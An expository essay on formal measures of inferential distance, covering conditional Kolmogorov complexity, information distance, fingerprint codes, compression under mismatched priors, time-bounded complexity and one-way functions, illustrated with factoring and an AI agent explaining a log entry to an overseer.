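# Formal measures of inferential distance: description length, proof length and interactive proofs

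## Inferential distance and what a measure of it would have to count

Inferential distance is the gap between what a listener already knows and accepts and a conclusion that a speaker has reached, made up of the steps or concepts the listener still lacks. The term comes from online writing about reasoning and has no agreed unit. Theoretical computer science has exact measures of things that look closely related, such as the length of the shortest message that yields a conclusion, the length of its shortest proof, and the resources needed to convince a sceptic who has little time. Whether any of these measures inferential distance depends on what the informal idea includes, and it includes several different things.

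The usual starting point is a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis only had to tell the others where it was, since they already knew what an oasis was and why people drink water. Almost nobody was more than one inferential step from anybody else. Conclusions in modern disciplines are a hundred steps from common knowledge, yet people still expect one. Speakers go back one step in their explanations when they need to go back several, and listeners who see no obvious support for a claim decide that the speaker is a fool. The evolutionary part is a conjecture for which he offers no data, and overconfidence about how quickly people can be taught would produce the same failures.

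His example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". A physicist, who has absorbed the history of science from Newton to Einstein, finds this a powerful argument. Someone without that training hears a mildly interesting remark, and the biologist seems arrogant for being so confident in it.

LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, keeps a reference page titled *Inferential Distance*. An earlier version of the page defined the term as the number of steps of inference that person A needs in order to reach person B's conclusion. The later version counts the steps or concepts a person needs to share before the two can communicate the point at all. These two counts can differ. The page lists what a listener with no scientific background would need to understand before hearing any evidence for evolution: what evidence is, what counts as evidence, and why some kinds are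 worth more than others. These concepts help the listener follow the argument from fossils to common descent but are not steps in it, so a listener could have all of them and still face a long argument.

### Four costs under one name

Contributors to the forum have tried to quantify the distance using ideas from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. On that approach, a listener hears an utterance U and infers which thought T the speaker most probably meant, based on how likely T was beforehand, P(T), and how likely a speaker with that thought would be to choose those words, P(U|T). A large distance would then be a mismatch between the speaker's and listener's estimates of P(U|T), where the speaker thinks the words clearly express the thought but the listener does not.

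One commenter objected that a listener can understand exactly what a speaker means and still think it almost certainly false, while the speaker sees it as the inevitable conclusion of a long chain of reasoning from self-evident premises. In the commenter's experience, misreading had rarely been the obstacle. The objection seems right, and Shannon's formula as it stands does not account for it. P(T) is the probability that the speaker *means* T, and a listener can be certain of that while giving T itself a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true.

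The informal idea of inferential distance combines four quantities. Two concern grasping a claim, and they are the length of the message and the work the listener does to unpack it. The other two concern accepting the claim. The listener may need a justification, which is an argument from premises they already hold, and the third quantity is its length. A listener who has no such argument may instead test the speaker, who might be mistaken or lying, and the fourth quantity is the work that testing takes.

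A small arithmetic example shows how some of these measures differ. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker the question of whether an ordinary person knows the prime factors of 1591. Most people can work out whether 43 × 37 = 1591 (it is 40² − 3²), but they struggle to find the prime factors unprompted, though the two answers have the same content. Suppose a speaker who knows the factors tells a listener. Sending the number 37 takes six binary digits, and in principle the speaker could send nothing, because 1591 already determines its own factors. But a listener who receives nothing and tries the primes in order needs twelve divisions to reach 37, while one who receives the six digits needs only one. The justification is also short, consisting of one multiplication and a quick check that 37 and 43 are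 prime. The listener hardly needs to trust the speaker, since a single division exposes a false answer.

The contrast becomes extreme with larger numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes numbers of about 400 decimal digits that nobody has factored and that probably nobody could factor with all the computing equipment now available. An empty message leaves the listener to factor such a number unaided, while a message giving a 200-digit factor, about 660 binary digits, leaves only one long division. A longer message can thus save the listener an enormous amount of work, and any measure that combines message length and work hides this trade-off. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, combines them in a model of how a speaker picks an answer to a "why?" question, where a single cost term covers both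 producing and processing each message. That is reasonable for predicting which explanation a cooperative speaker will choose, which is their purpose, but it would be a poor choice for someone who wants to know where the difficulty of an explanation lies.

The effort of checking a claim needs a different example, because in arithmetic checking a claim is nearly the same as justifying it. Suppose a speaker claims to be able to tell two wines apart, and the listener cannot taste any difference. The listener secretly tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour, asks the speaker which it is, and repeats this twenty times. Someone who is only guessing gets all twenty right with probability 1 in 1,048,576. After twenty correct answers, the listener has excellent grounds for believing the claim but still has no idea what the speaker is tasting.

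That listener has received a conclusion and is justified in accepting it, but does not understand it. The definition of understanding is disputed. *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023), a paper that models explanation in formal logic, equates understanding an explanation with being able to justify every hypothesis and every deduction step in it. This definition is exact, but it ties understanding to justification, so a student who had verified each line of a proof without seeing why the proof works would count as understanding it. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) gives understanding a separate score between 0 and 1 and defines the effectiveness of an explanation as the change in the listener's score, which is negative if the listener ends up understanding less.

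### What a measure should do

The inferential distance d(L → c) is how much it takes to bring a listener with knowledge L to the conclusion c. Its value has to depend on what L includes. Aaronson explains that most formal accounts of knowledge treat a person who knows some facts as also knowing everything that follows from them, which philosophers call logical omniscience. For a logically omniscient listener who accepts the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is at distance zero, and the only thing left to communicate is private information, as in the oasis example. Real listeners can't work out everything that follows from what they know, so L has to include some limit on what they can work out.

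Aaronson suggests thinking of much of knowledge as having a method that answers a whole family of questions in reasonable time. Somebody can have a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring, which resolves the puzzle about 1591. One difficulty, he admits, is that any one question belongs to many families. It is hard in general to tell whether a number is composite (has factors other than itself and 1), but easy for 432,150 once you notice that it ends in 0. A speaker who points to the last digit shortens the inferential distance without supplying any new fact.

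The measure should also allow asymmetry. The word "distance" is misleading here because geometrical distance is the same in both directions. The effort a biologist needs to explain evolution to a physicist is a poor guide to the effort the physicist needs to explain quantum mechanics in return.

Then there is the matter of chains. If a speaker first teaches c₁ and afterwards c₂, the costs ought to satisfy

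d(L → c₂) ≤ d(L → c₁) + d(L + c₁ → c₂),

where L + c₁ is the listener's knowledge after learning c₁. In words, the direct route should never cost more than a route with a stop on the way. Demanding equality would be too strict, because the stop may be a detour. The formula also allows for reuse: a listener who has learned what counts as evidence in order to follow the case for evolution does not pay for it again when the subject turns to germs. Counting steps will not do as it stands, though. "A hundred inferential steps" has no definite size if one step is a syllogism and another is a term of calculus, so the measure needs a unit.

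Finally, someone has to be able to estimate it. A speaker cannot look inside the listener's head, and asking does not settle the matter, since, as *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* notes, listeners can believe that an explanation worked better than it did. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, show how much can turn on the speaker's ignorance alone. In their model the speaker's knowledge is a network of N_R concepts, and the listener shares N_K of them. The speaker tries one concept after another until one turns out to be common ground, and then builds a path from it to the target. If every concept connects to every other, which is the easiest case for the speaker, the expected number of attempts is

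N_R / (N_K + 1).

If the speaker has 300 concepts and shares 10 with the listener, finding a shared one takes about 27 attempts on average. If they share only 2, it takes about 100. Doubling the speaker's knowledge while the shared part stays fixed doubles the search, which may be part of why experts explain badly. Each attempt takes time, and repeated failure eventually lowers the expected benefit of another, so two honest and willing people can rationally give up even though they have common ground.

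The formula is simple, but it measures only the effort of finding a place to begin. Truong and colleagues let the listener accept any path from shared ground, however long, so the formula leaves out unpacking work and justification length. Using it also requires knowing N_K, which is what the speaker is unsure of.

### The notions of computation behind the formal measures

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three bits are enough to identify one of eight doors. A program is a finite string of bits that instructs a machine, and a universal machine can run any program, much as one laptop can run both chess and tax software. A program can be much shorter than its output. For example, the instruction "print 01 five hundred times" takes a few dozen characters and produces a thousand digits.

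Complexity theory studies how the time or memory a task needs grows with the size n of the input. Polynomial growth is growth like n or n², and exponential growth is growth like 2ⁿ. At n = 10, n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is roughly 10³⁰. Aaronson compares the gap to the difference between reading one 400-page book and every possible 400-page book. Euclid's method for deciding whether two numbers share a factor needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Trying every smaller number as a factor takes twice as long for each extra binary digit. Theorists treat polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible". The convention has exceptions, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is useless, but it matches practice often enough that they keep it.

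PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. For example, a game that lasts 20 moves, with ten options at each move, has 10²⁰ lines of play. To find out whether the first player can force a win, a machine can follow these lines one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. This could take a very long time, but the machine needs to store little more than the current line and some notes on the results so far.

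A proof system is a fixed set of rules under which anyone can check a purported proof quickly and only true statements have proofs. For example, two rules for addition are that x + 0 = x, and that x plus the successor of y equals the successor of x + y. These rules give a three-line proof that 2 + 2 = 4. The rule for zero gives 2 + 0 = 2, the rule for successors then gives 2 + 1 = 3, and applying it again gives 2 + 2 = 4. A checker only has to compare each line with the rules and the earlier lines. Finding a proof of n symbols by blind search, however, means going through about 2ⁿ candidates. Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the search finished. Whether some general method does much better is the open P versus NP problem, and nearly all specialists expect that none does.

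When a listener checks a claim from a speaker who may be wrong or dishonest, computer scientists call the speaker the prover and the listener the verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier has little and is usually limited to polynomial time. In the wine test, the taster is the prover and the person with the coin is the verifier. The test has completeness because a taster with a real ability passes, and soundness because a bluffer almost never does, whatever their strategy.

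Each formal measure captures only one or two of the four quantities. Conditional complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the conclusion when given what the listener knows, captures message length. It ignores the listener's work, so conveying the factors of a known 400-digit number takes very few bits. Time-bounded versions, which require the program to finish within a set number of steps, also account for unpacking work. Proof length, in a system that both parties accept, captures justification length. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier may ask the prover random questions, capture the work of checking, and they can convince the verifier without providing an argument to repeat to a third person.

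## The shortest message given what the listener knows

Of the four quantities, message length has the cleanest definition. Let x be the conclusion and y everything the listener knows, both written as strings of binary digits, and fix a machine U that takes a program p and an input y. Then

K(x|y) = min { length of p : U(p, y) = x }.

The program represents the speaker's message, and the machine given y represents the listener. If y is empty, the quantity is K(x).

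If the listener already knows x, a program that copies its input is enough, so K(x|x) is a small constant. If y has nothing to do with x, the program has to contain all the information in x, so K(x|y) is about K(x). Once the listener understands a yes-or-no question, such as "Do humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor?", a speaker can convey either answer in about one bit. This measure therefore misses most of the trouble that Yudkowsky's biologist runs into, except for the work of explaining the question.

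### One log entry, two overseers

Suppose an AI agent has made a decision, and a human overseer asks which of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) log entries triggered it. If the overseer has the log, the agent can send the entry's position, which takes 20 bits. Otherwise, it must send the entry itself, which might take 800 bits after compression. Having the log therefore shortens the message by 780 bits. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* uses the same subtraction, K(x) − K(x|y), to measure the information that a listener's internal state contains about the thing to be explained.

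Some entries need fewer than 20 bits because they have short descriptions, such as "the last one" or "the only one with a negative amount". But there are only 2¹⁹ − 1 programs shorter than 19 bits, so more than half of the entries need at least 19 bits on any machine.

The 20 bits only identify an entry. Every 20-bit string picks out some entry, so a false pointer looks the same as a true one. Looking up the entry gives the overseer no evidence that it triggered the decision and doesn't explain why such an entry would. To explain why, the agent would have to send more information, such as the rule it applied, which has its own complexity.

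### How the costs add up

The definition depends on the choice of machine. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, a paper whose results they first announced in 1993, give the standard theorem that limits this dependence, known as the invariance theorem. There is a universal machine U such that for every other machine F

K_U(x|y) ≤ K_F(x|y) + c_F,

where the constant c_F depends on F but not on x or y. The reason is that U can imitate F if the message opens with a description of F, and c_F is the length of that opening.

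Programs in this version of the theory are self-delimiting, which means that the machine can tell where a program ends without any punctuation. For an 800-bit string this costs about 16 extra bits. In return, a speaker can put two messages end to end. A message that conveys c₁ to a listener with knowledge L, followed by one that conveys c₂ to somebody who has both L and c₁, conveys c₂ to the original listener. So

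K(c₂|L) ≤ K(c₁|L) + K(c₂|L, c₁) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on the strings. In the older version of the theory, without self-delimiting programs, the error term is logarithmic. Either way, conditional complexity satisfies the requirement that a direct route should never cost more than a route with a stop on the way.

Stopping to teach the overseer something first can take far more bits than sending the message directly. If the log's entries are unrelated to one another, the agent could send the whole log and then the entry's position in 838,860,820 bits, or just send the entry in 800. A smaller lesson may save bits overall. If a 10,000-bit description of the log's format shortens each later entry from 800 bits to 300, the shorter entries make up for the description after 20 entries.

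The chain rule is a stronger statement about conveying both things:

K(c₁, c₂|L) = K(c₁|L) + K(c₂|L, c₁), up to a logarithmic term.

One half of this follows from the end-to-end trick again. The other half, which is harder to prove, means that no scheme for conveying the two conclusions together saves more than a logarithmic number of bits. Bennett and colleagues give a version that is exact up to a constant, K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x, K(x)) + O(1), in which the listener is also given the number K(x).

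The left-hand side does not depend on the order of c₁ and c₂, so teaching c₁ and then c₂ takes the same total message length as teaching c₂ first, up to a logarithmic term. Few teachers would accept this, since a textbook is much harder to read from the last chapter to the first. The measure leaves out this difference because it doesn't count the listener's computation. A listener with unlimited time can store the last chapter and make sense of it later.

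### Why explanation runs one way

Bennett and colleagues define a distance between two objects, such as pictures. The information distance between x and y is the length of the shortest program that can turn x into y and also y into x. A photograph and its negative are close by this measure, because "invert every pixel" turns either into the other. They differ at every pixel, so a measure that counts differing pixels would put them as far apart as possible.

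One program can serve in both directions more often than one might expect. Take x = 1011 and y = 0110, and write down a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. Flipping the digits of x at those places produces y, and flipping the digits of y there produces x. For long unrelated random strings of equal length, this string of differences is as short as a program for either direction can be. The main theorem of *Information Distance* is that something similar always works, so that the distance equals

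max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

up to a logarithmic term. The information for the harder direction can always be made to include nearly all the information for the easier one. Bauwens (2020), in *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*, proved that the logarithmic term cannot be reduced to a constant in general, but that it can for strings of equal length whose distance is at least logarithmic in that length.

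Bennett and colleagues reject K(y|x) on its own as a distance because it is not symmetric. A tiny program can turn a long random string into the empty string by deleting everything, yet nobody would call the two strings close. This asymmetry suits explanation, because the speaker has to supply what the listener lacks but the listener doesn't have to unlearn whatever else they know.

The symmetric measure would rank the two overseers the wrong way round. For the overseer with the log, K(entry|log) is 20 bits, but K(log|entry) is about 839 million, since a single entry reveals almost nothing about the others. The measure takes the larger of the two, 839 million bits. For the overseer with no log, it gives 800 bits. It therefore places the overseer who knows nothing about a million times closer to the answer, and everything else the other overseer learns increases their distance from it. Adding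 the two directions instead of taking the larger has the same defect. These distances are good for measuring how similar two people's pictures of a subject are, but not how much a listener still needs to be told.

### A listener whose knowledge the speaker cannot see

So far the agent has known what the overseer holds. Now suppose the overseer has about a million entries but has sorted and filtered them in ways the agent cannot see. Sending an entry's position no longer works, because entry 52,117 in the agent's copy may be somewhere else in the overseer's or missing. The agent seems to have to send 800 bits again.

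A random fingerprint avoids this. The agent tosses a coin for each digit position in the entry to decide whether to include it, counts the 1s at the included positions, and sends one bit for whether the count is odd. Take any other entry of the same length. It differs from the right one somewhere, and the coin for that position is as likely to make the two results differ as to make them agree, so the wrong entry produces the same bit exactly half the time. After 30 independent rounds it matches with probability 2⁻³⁰. The overseer computes the same 30 bits for every entry they hold and looks for the match. The expected number of false matches is

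(2²⁰ − 1) × 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁰,

about one in a thousand. The agent has paid 30 bits where 20 would have done for a known log, and each further bit would halve the error. Bauwens and Zimand (2019), in *Universal almost optimal compression and Slepian-Wolf coding in probabilistic polynomial time*, state the general rule: log(M/ε) bits are enough for M candidates and an error probability of ε (logarithms here are to base 2). The agent needs to know roughly how many entries the overseer has, but not which ones.

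The agent and the overseer need the same 24,000 coin tosses. They can agree on these long before the decision, but if the agent had to send them, it would do better to send the entry itself. Another method in the same paper avoids the shared tosses. The agent divides the entry, read as one large number, by a random prime and sends the prime and the remainder. For the log, this takes about 92 bits. Some randomness is still necessary, because any fixed rule that shortens entries gives two of them the same fingerprint, and an overseer who holds both cannot tell which one the agent means. Bauwens and Zimand prove that a deterministic encoder meant to work for every listener would need an allowance of at least n − 6 extra bits on a string of n bits, so it would do little better than sending the whole string.

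A log is a ready-made list of candidates. Most listeners have no list, only some body of knowledge y, but they can in principle make one, by running every program shorter than k bits on y and collecting the outputs. There are fewer than 2^k outputs, and if K(x|y) is below k then x is among them. A fingerprint slightly longer than k bits should therefore pick it out. This is the idea behind a theorem of the mathematician Andrei Muchnik, which Musatov, Romashchenko and Shen (2009), in *Variations on Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem*, state and prove in new ways. If K(x) < n and K(x|y) < k, there is a message p such that

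- p is at most k + O(log n) bits long,
- a listener with y and p needs only O(log n) further bits to get x,
- a speaker with x needs only O(log n) bits of advice to write p.

Here O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. The last condition means that a speaker who has never seen y can write a message nearly as short as the best one anybody could write knowing y. Without that condition, the theorem would only restate the definition of K(x|y).

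The advice is small but depends on the listener. One proof by Musatov and colleagues uses a fixed table that allows each possible x at most n^c fingerprints, for some constant c. The listener's candidates turn up one at a time, in an order the speaker cannot know, and the listener gives each one a permitted fingerprint that is still free. The proof shows that some table lets the listener do this for up to 2^k candidates without running out. The speaker then needs advice to know which of its permitted fingerprints x received, and specifying one out of n^c takes c log n bits.

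Bauwens and Zimand replace the advice with randomness. Their encoder takes x, a target length m and an error probability, and runs in polynomial time. With high probability, the message works for any listener for whom K(x|y) is somewhat below m (the margin grows roughly as the square of a logarithm). For example, if the receiver has an obsolete version of a file, the sender can update it by transmitting only slightly more than the information in the changes, without ever seeing the old version. The sender does need an estimate of how much the receiver lacks, which may be the hardest thing to know in ordinary explanation. If the estimate is too low, the right candidate isn't on the list. At least in the log example, the overseer would usually notice, because if the entry is missing from their copy, they will find no match about 999 times in 1,000.

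The method extends to several speakers who do not consult each other. Suppose Alice knows a line and Bob knows a point on it, each described by two n-bit numbers. Together they hold 3n bits of information rather than 4n, because the line and one coordinate of the point determine the other. Bauwens and Zimand show that Alice and Bob can each send about 1.5n bits, without seeing the other's message, and a listener who receives both messages can recover the line and the point. Each speaker addresses a listener who knows something the speaker has not seen.

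The speaker can write the message quickly, but the listener may never manage to decode it. A laptop can easily check a million fingerprints. But a listener with no list, for whom k is 800, has more than 10²⁴⁰ programs to try, some of which never stop, and there is no general method for telling which. Bauwens and Zimand acknowledge that their scheme cannot be practical, because decoding at this level of compression takes longer than any computable bound.

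### Speakers and listeners with different expectations

Fingerprints treat all the candidates alike, but listeners find some messages more likely than others. If speaker and listener agree that a message m has probability p(m), the speaker can convey it in about log 1/p(m) bits by giving likelier messages shorter codes. With the usual codes, however, even a slight difference in their expectations can garble everything. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues look for a code that works when the speaker's probabilities p and the listener's probabilities q differ by at most a factor α in either direction for every message.

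Their code uses a shared random dictionary that lists each message under one random string of every length. The speaker sends the shortest string for m under which every other listed message m′ is less than 1/α² times as probable as m, according to p. The listener looks up the string and takes the message that is most probable according to q. This always works, because

q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α p(m′) ≥ q(m′).

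The expected length of the message is at most log 1/p(m) + 2 log α + 2 bits, where p(m) is the probability the agent gives the right entry and α is the factor by which the overseer's probabilities may differ from the agent's. If p(m) is 1/1,024, the bound is 12 bits when the overseer shares the agent's expectations exactly, and 20 bits when the overseer's probabilities may be off by a factor of 16.

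Juba and colleagues interpret α as the breadth of the audience. An author writing for close colleagues can use a small α and be brief, while one writing for several disciplines needs a larger α and more words. On their account, ambiguity helps make language compact. They prove that a code in which every string has one fixed meaning for everybody must use nearly as many bits for some messages as a plain numbering of all messages would, even when both parties are already certain what the message will be.

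The overhead of 2 log α is nearly the lowest possible. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, prove this for codes that never fail, and show that an overhead of about log α + log 1/ε is enough if the parties tolerate a failure probability of ε. They also point out that the overhead falls to at most about log α when the listener can tell the speaker to stop. This may be one reason why explaining something takes fewer words in conversation than in print.

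The number of extra bits is strikingly small. Suppose the speaker gives a message a probability of one half and the listener gives it one in a billion. Then α is 500 million, and 2 log α is about 58 bits, or some seven characters of text. Seven characters are too few to close an inferential gap of that kind. The 58 bits do nothing to make the listener believe the message, because p and q are probabilities of what the speaker may *mean*, as in the approach based on Shannon's theory. The model also does not cover a listener who lacks one of the concepts in the message, since that listener gives the message zero probability and no finite α is large enough. Juba and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats all misunderstandings as equally serious and that they do not consider how much computation the code requires.

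### Estimating a quantity that nobody can compute

No program computes K(x|y) for every x and y. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. K(x|y) therefore seems useless to a speaker who wants to know the inferential distance to a listener.

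Upper estimates are available, however. Anyone can run all programs side by side on y, and whenever one of them outputs x, its length is an upper bound. The bound falls towards K(x|y) as time passes, though there is no general way to tell when it has arrived. Probability models give bounds much faster. Bennett and colleagues prove that K(x|y) is at most f(x, y) plus a constant for every function f that a machine can approximate from above and that satisfies

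Σₓ 2^(−f(x, y)) ≤ 1.

If a computable model assigns x the probability p(x|y), then −log₂ p(x|y) satisfies the condition, because probabilities add up to at most 1. A language model assigns probabilities one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the bits for the tokens add up. If the model has the log in its prompt and gives each of the entry's ten tokens a probability of 1/4, the estimate is 20 bits. Compressors do much the same job. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* treats compressing text and modelling it as equivalent, and cites Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate that written English carries about 1 bit per character. At that rate, 800 bits is a paragraph of about 800 characters.

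I would not want to lean on these numbers too heavily.

These estimates can be too high or too low for a speaker planning an explanation. A general-purpose compressor needs about 3.3 million bits for the first million decimal digits of π, although a short program prints them all. A language model's code length covers wording as well as content, so if a thousand sentences would convey the conclusion equally well, the code length of any one of them is about 10 bits too high. But the model's estimate applies to a listener who has read all of its training data, including any textbook left out of the prompt, so it may be far too low for a beginner.

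The constant in the theorem also matters here because it has to cover a description of the model, and a model with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 160 billion bits to write down. As a bound on K for a bare machine, "20 bits plus a constant" therefore doesn't help distinguish 20 bits from 800.

### The additive constant

The constant causes problems outside language models too. Storing the whole log inside the machine U gives another universal machine, U′. On U′, the overseer with no log also needs only 20 bits, because the machine that stands for that overseer already contains the entries. The invariance theorem permits this, since it allows description lengths on the two machines to differ by a constant, which here is about the size of the log.

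If we store everything a listener knows, y, in the machine, K(x) on the new machine is about the same as K(x|y) on the old one. The difference between knowing y and not knowing it becomes part of the constant. A machine designed to print x when given a one-bit program even reduces K(x) to a single bit. Sileno and Dessalles (2023) note in a footnote to *From Probabilistic Programming to Complexity-based Programming* that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine's operators and symbols. This is mostly harmless for mathematicians, because they study strings that grow without limit while the constant stays the same size. It matters more for explanation, where the conclusions are short and the background knowledge is enormous.

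The usual reply is to fix the machine and compare differences. Dessalles (2008) does both in *Simplicity Theory*, a theory of what people find unexpected. His machine has the abilities and knowledge of the person observing the event. Its resources are also limited, which makes the complexity computable. Unexpectedness is the complexity of producing the event minus the complexity of describing it. Applied to explanation, this approach puts the knowledge that all the compared listeners share in the machine and the knowledge that differs between them in y.

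Changing the machine can shift each of the two complexities by up to c, so it can shift their difference by up to 2c. The constant cancels in the subtraction only if the change adds the same amount to the length of every program. For example, switching to the machine with the log inside reduces the gap between the overseers from 780 bits to about zero.

A counting argument shows that the gap of roughly 780 bits holds on any ordinary machine chosen in advance, even if a translator between two such machines would take 100,000 bits. Suppose someone fixes the machine before the log exists, and the entry is then equally likely to be any of 2⁸⁰⁰ strings. Fewer than 2⁷⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 790 bits, so the chance that one of them produces the entry is below one in a thousand. Given the log, most entries still need 19 or 20 bits. The argument requires a large set of alternatives with known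 probabilities, which the theory of evolution, unlike a log, does not provide.

Fixing the machine therefore works well for listeners who share a background and differ by something that someone could write down, such as a log or a chapter that one of them has read. It doesn't give absolute figures. "This theorem lies 5,000 bits from common knowledge" means nothing until someone specifies the machine, and a different machine could make the figure 50. The problem is worse when a biologist explains evolution first to a physicist and then to someone without scientific training. Those listeners differ mainly in habits of reasoning that nobody has written down, so the result depends on how much of that difference the theorist puts into y and how much into the machine.

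## Listeners with limited time to compute

When a conclusion follows from what the listener already knows, working it out is the whole difficulty, and conditional complexity comes to almost nothing.

### Why proofs cost nothing

Suppose a listener accepts the axioms and rules of some proof system and knows the statement of a theorem T, but not its proof. A program can supply the proof without any help from the speaker:

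1. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a program can go through all strings in order, starting with the shortest.
2. The rules of the system let the program check whether a given string is a proof of T.
3. If T has a proof, the program eventually reaches one, prints it and stops.
4. The same program works for every theorem, because T is its input. Call its length s bits.
5. K(x|y) counts the length of the program and nothing else.

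So K(first proof of T | T) ≤ s for every provable T, however long the proof is. The program can also search for a proof of T and a proof of its negation in parallel, so if the axioms settle a yes-or-no question, the speaker doesn't need to send any bits to answer it.

The measure therefore treats every listener as logically omniscient, counting the facts a listener lacks but not the inference the listener has to do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, so running a short program f on data x can add little to the data's complexity, however long the program runs.

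A good speaker would often choose a longer and clearer proof than the first one in the list, which is the shortest. Specifying that proof could take many bits, but they wouldn't measure the inference either. They only distinguish the proof from other proofs of T, and a rambling proof would usually need more of them than a neat one. Premise 5 is the one to give up, because blind search takes exponential time, which no listener has.

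### A factor that took until 1903

The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 has 21 digits. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that it was composite, but his method did not produce a factor. Frank Nelson Cole, an American mathematician, supplied the factors in 1903:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The smaller factor has constant complexity given the number, because a short program can divide the number by 3, 5, 7 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. By this measure, the factor is no further from the listener than the factor 3 is from someone who knows the number 15. But the program needs 96,853,860 divisions, which would take a person about 184 years at one a minute without rest. Stating the factor takes 28 bits, and the listener can check it with one division.

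The modern form of Lucas's test needs only 65 rounds of squaring, subtracting 2 and taking a remainder. It is therefore far easier to find out whether the number has factors than to find them, and a listener can be fully justified in believing that a factor exists without being any closer to naming it.

### Counting the time

The simplest repair is to set a time limit. Time-bounded complexity is

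K^t(x|y) = min { length of p : U(p, y) outputs x within t steps }.

The speaker does not need to send any of the factor if t allows 97 million divisions, but has to send nearly all of it if t allows only one. For values of t in between, the speaker can send the factor's leading binary digits and let the listener try every odd number that begins with them.

| Binary digits sent | Divisions left, at most | Digits sent + log₂ of divisions, rounded up |
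|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96,853,860 | 27 |
| 10 | 131,072 | 27 |
| 20 | 128 | 27 |
| 27 | 1 | 27 |

The figures leave out the fixed length of the program and a few bits of overhead. They are also upper bounds, because faster short programs exist. Pollard's rho, for example, usually finds a factor of this size in tens of thousands of steps.

If a listener has t steps for each lesson, a speaker who teaches c₁ and then c₂ gives the listener 2t steps in total. A message that conveys c₂ over two lessons may therefore fail when delivered in one, and this seems true of people as well.

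The choice of t is arbitrary, and the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that avoids it by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x|y) = min { length of p + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : U(p, y) outputs x within t steps }.

For the factor, trial division contributes about 27 bits plus the constant. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because once we have one program for x, only finitely many combinations of length and time could do better. Checking them all may take exponentially long.

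Charles Bennett defined the *logical depth* of a string x, with an allowance of s bits, as the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. If a speaker's explanation can be at most s bits longer than the shortest possible one, depth is the least time the listener needs to unpack it. A string of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program does little more than copy it out, and a repeating pattern is shallow too. A deep string has a short description, but every description nearly that short takes a long time to unpack.

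All three measures describe the same trade-off between message length and computing time. K^t limits the time and gives the shortest length, logical depth limits the length and gives the shortest time, and Kt gives the smallest sum of the length and the logarithm of the time.

### Why the order of lessons can matter

Symmetry of information is the rule that the order of two lessons hardly affects their total message length. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that the classical proof relies on exhaustive search and so doesn't work for listeners with limited time.

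Cryptography gives a reason to expect the symmetry to fail for listeners with limited time to compute. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method recovers an input from the output except in a negligible fraction of cases. Suppose f is a one-way function that rearranges the strings of n bits, x is one of those strings chosen at random, and y = f(x).

If the speaker teaches x first, that lesson takes about n bits. The listener can then compute y, so the second lesson takes a constant number of bits.

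Teaching y first also takes about n bits, since y is as random as x. Suppose c log n further bits were enough for the listener to get x quickly. There are only about n^c messages of that length, so somebody with no speaker could try each one, apply f to every result and see which gives y. This would invert f efficiently, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way. So for most x the second lesson takes more than c log n bits, however large c is, and teaching y first takes more bits in total than teaching x first, by more than any fixed multiple of log n.

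The argument assumes that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that researchers have many candidates but have never proved that any of them is one-way. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic claim does not directly break existing encryption, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023) proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a probabilistic version of time-bounded symmetry fails on average.

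One-way functions would also make time-bounded distances hard to estimate. A speaker can compute K^t by running every program for t steps, but there are exponentially many of them. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist exactly when every efficient method fails to compute K^t on at least a modest fraction of strings. An efficient method could still work on most strings, so this result is a weaker obstacle for a speaker than the uncomputability of K.

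The theorem shows that order can matter for a listener with limited time, but a textbook isn't encrypted, so the theorem doesn't explain why the last chapter is hard to read first. Goldberg and colleagues also consider programs that may make lucky guesses, as long as a wrong guess makes the program fail rather than give a wrong output. If these programs may also use random bits, symmetry holds on average, up to small terms. The asymmetry from cryptography therefore seems to come from the difficulty of finding an answer, since recognising the right one is easy in both directions.

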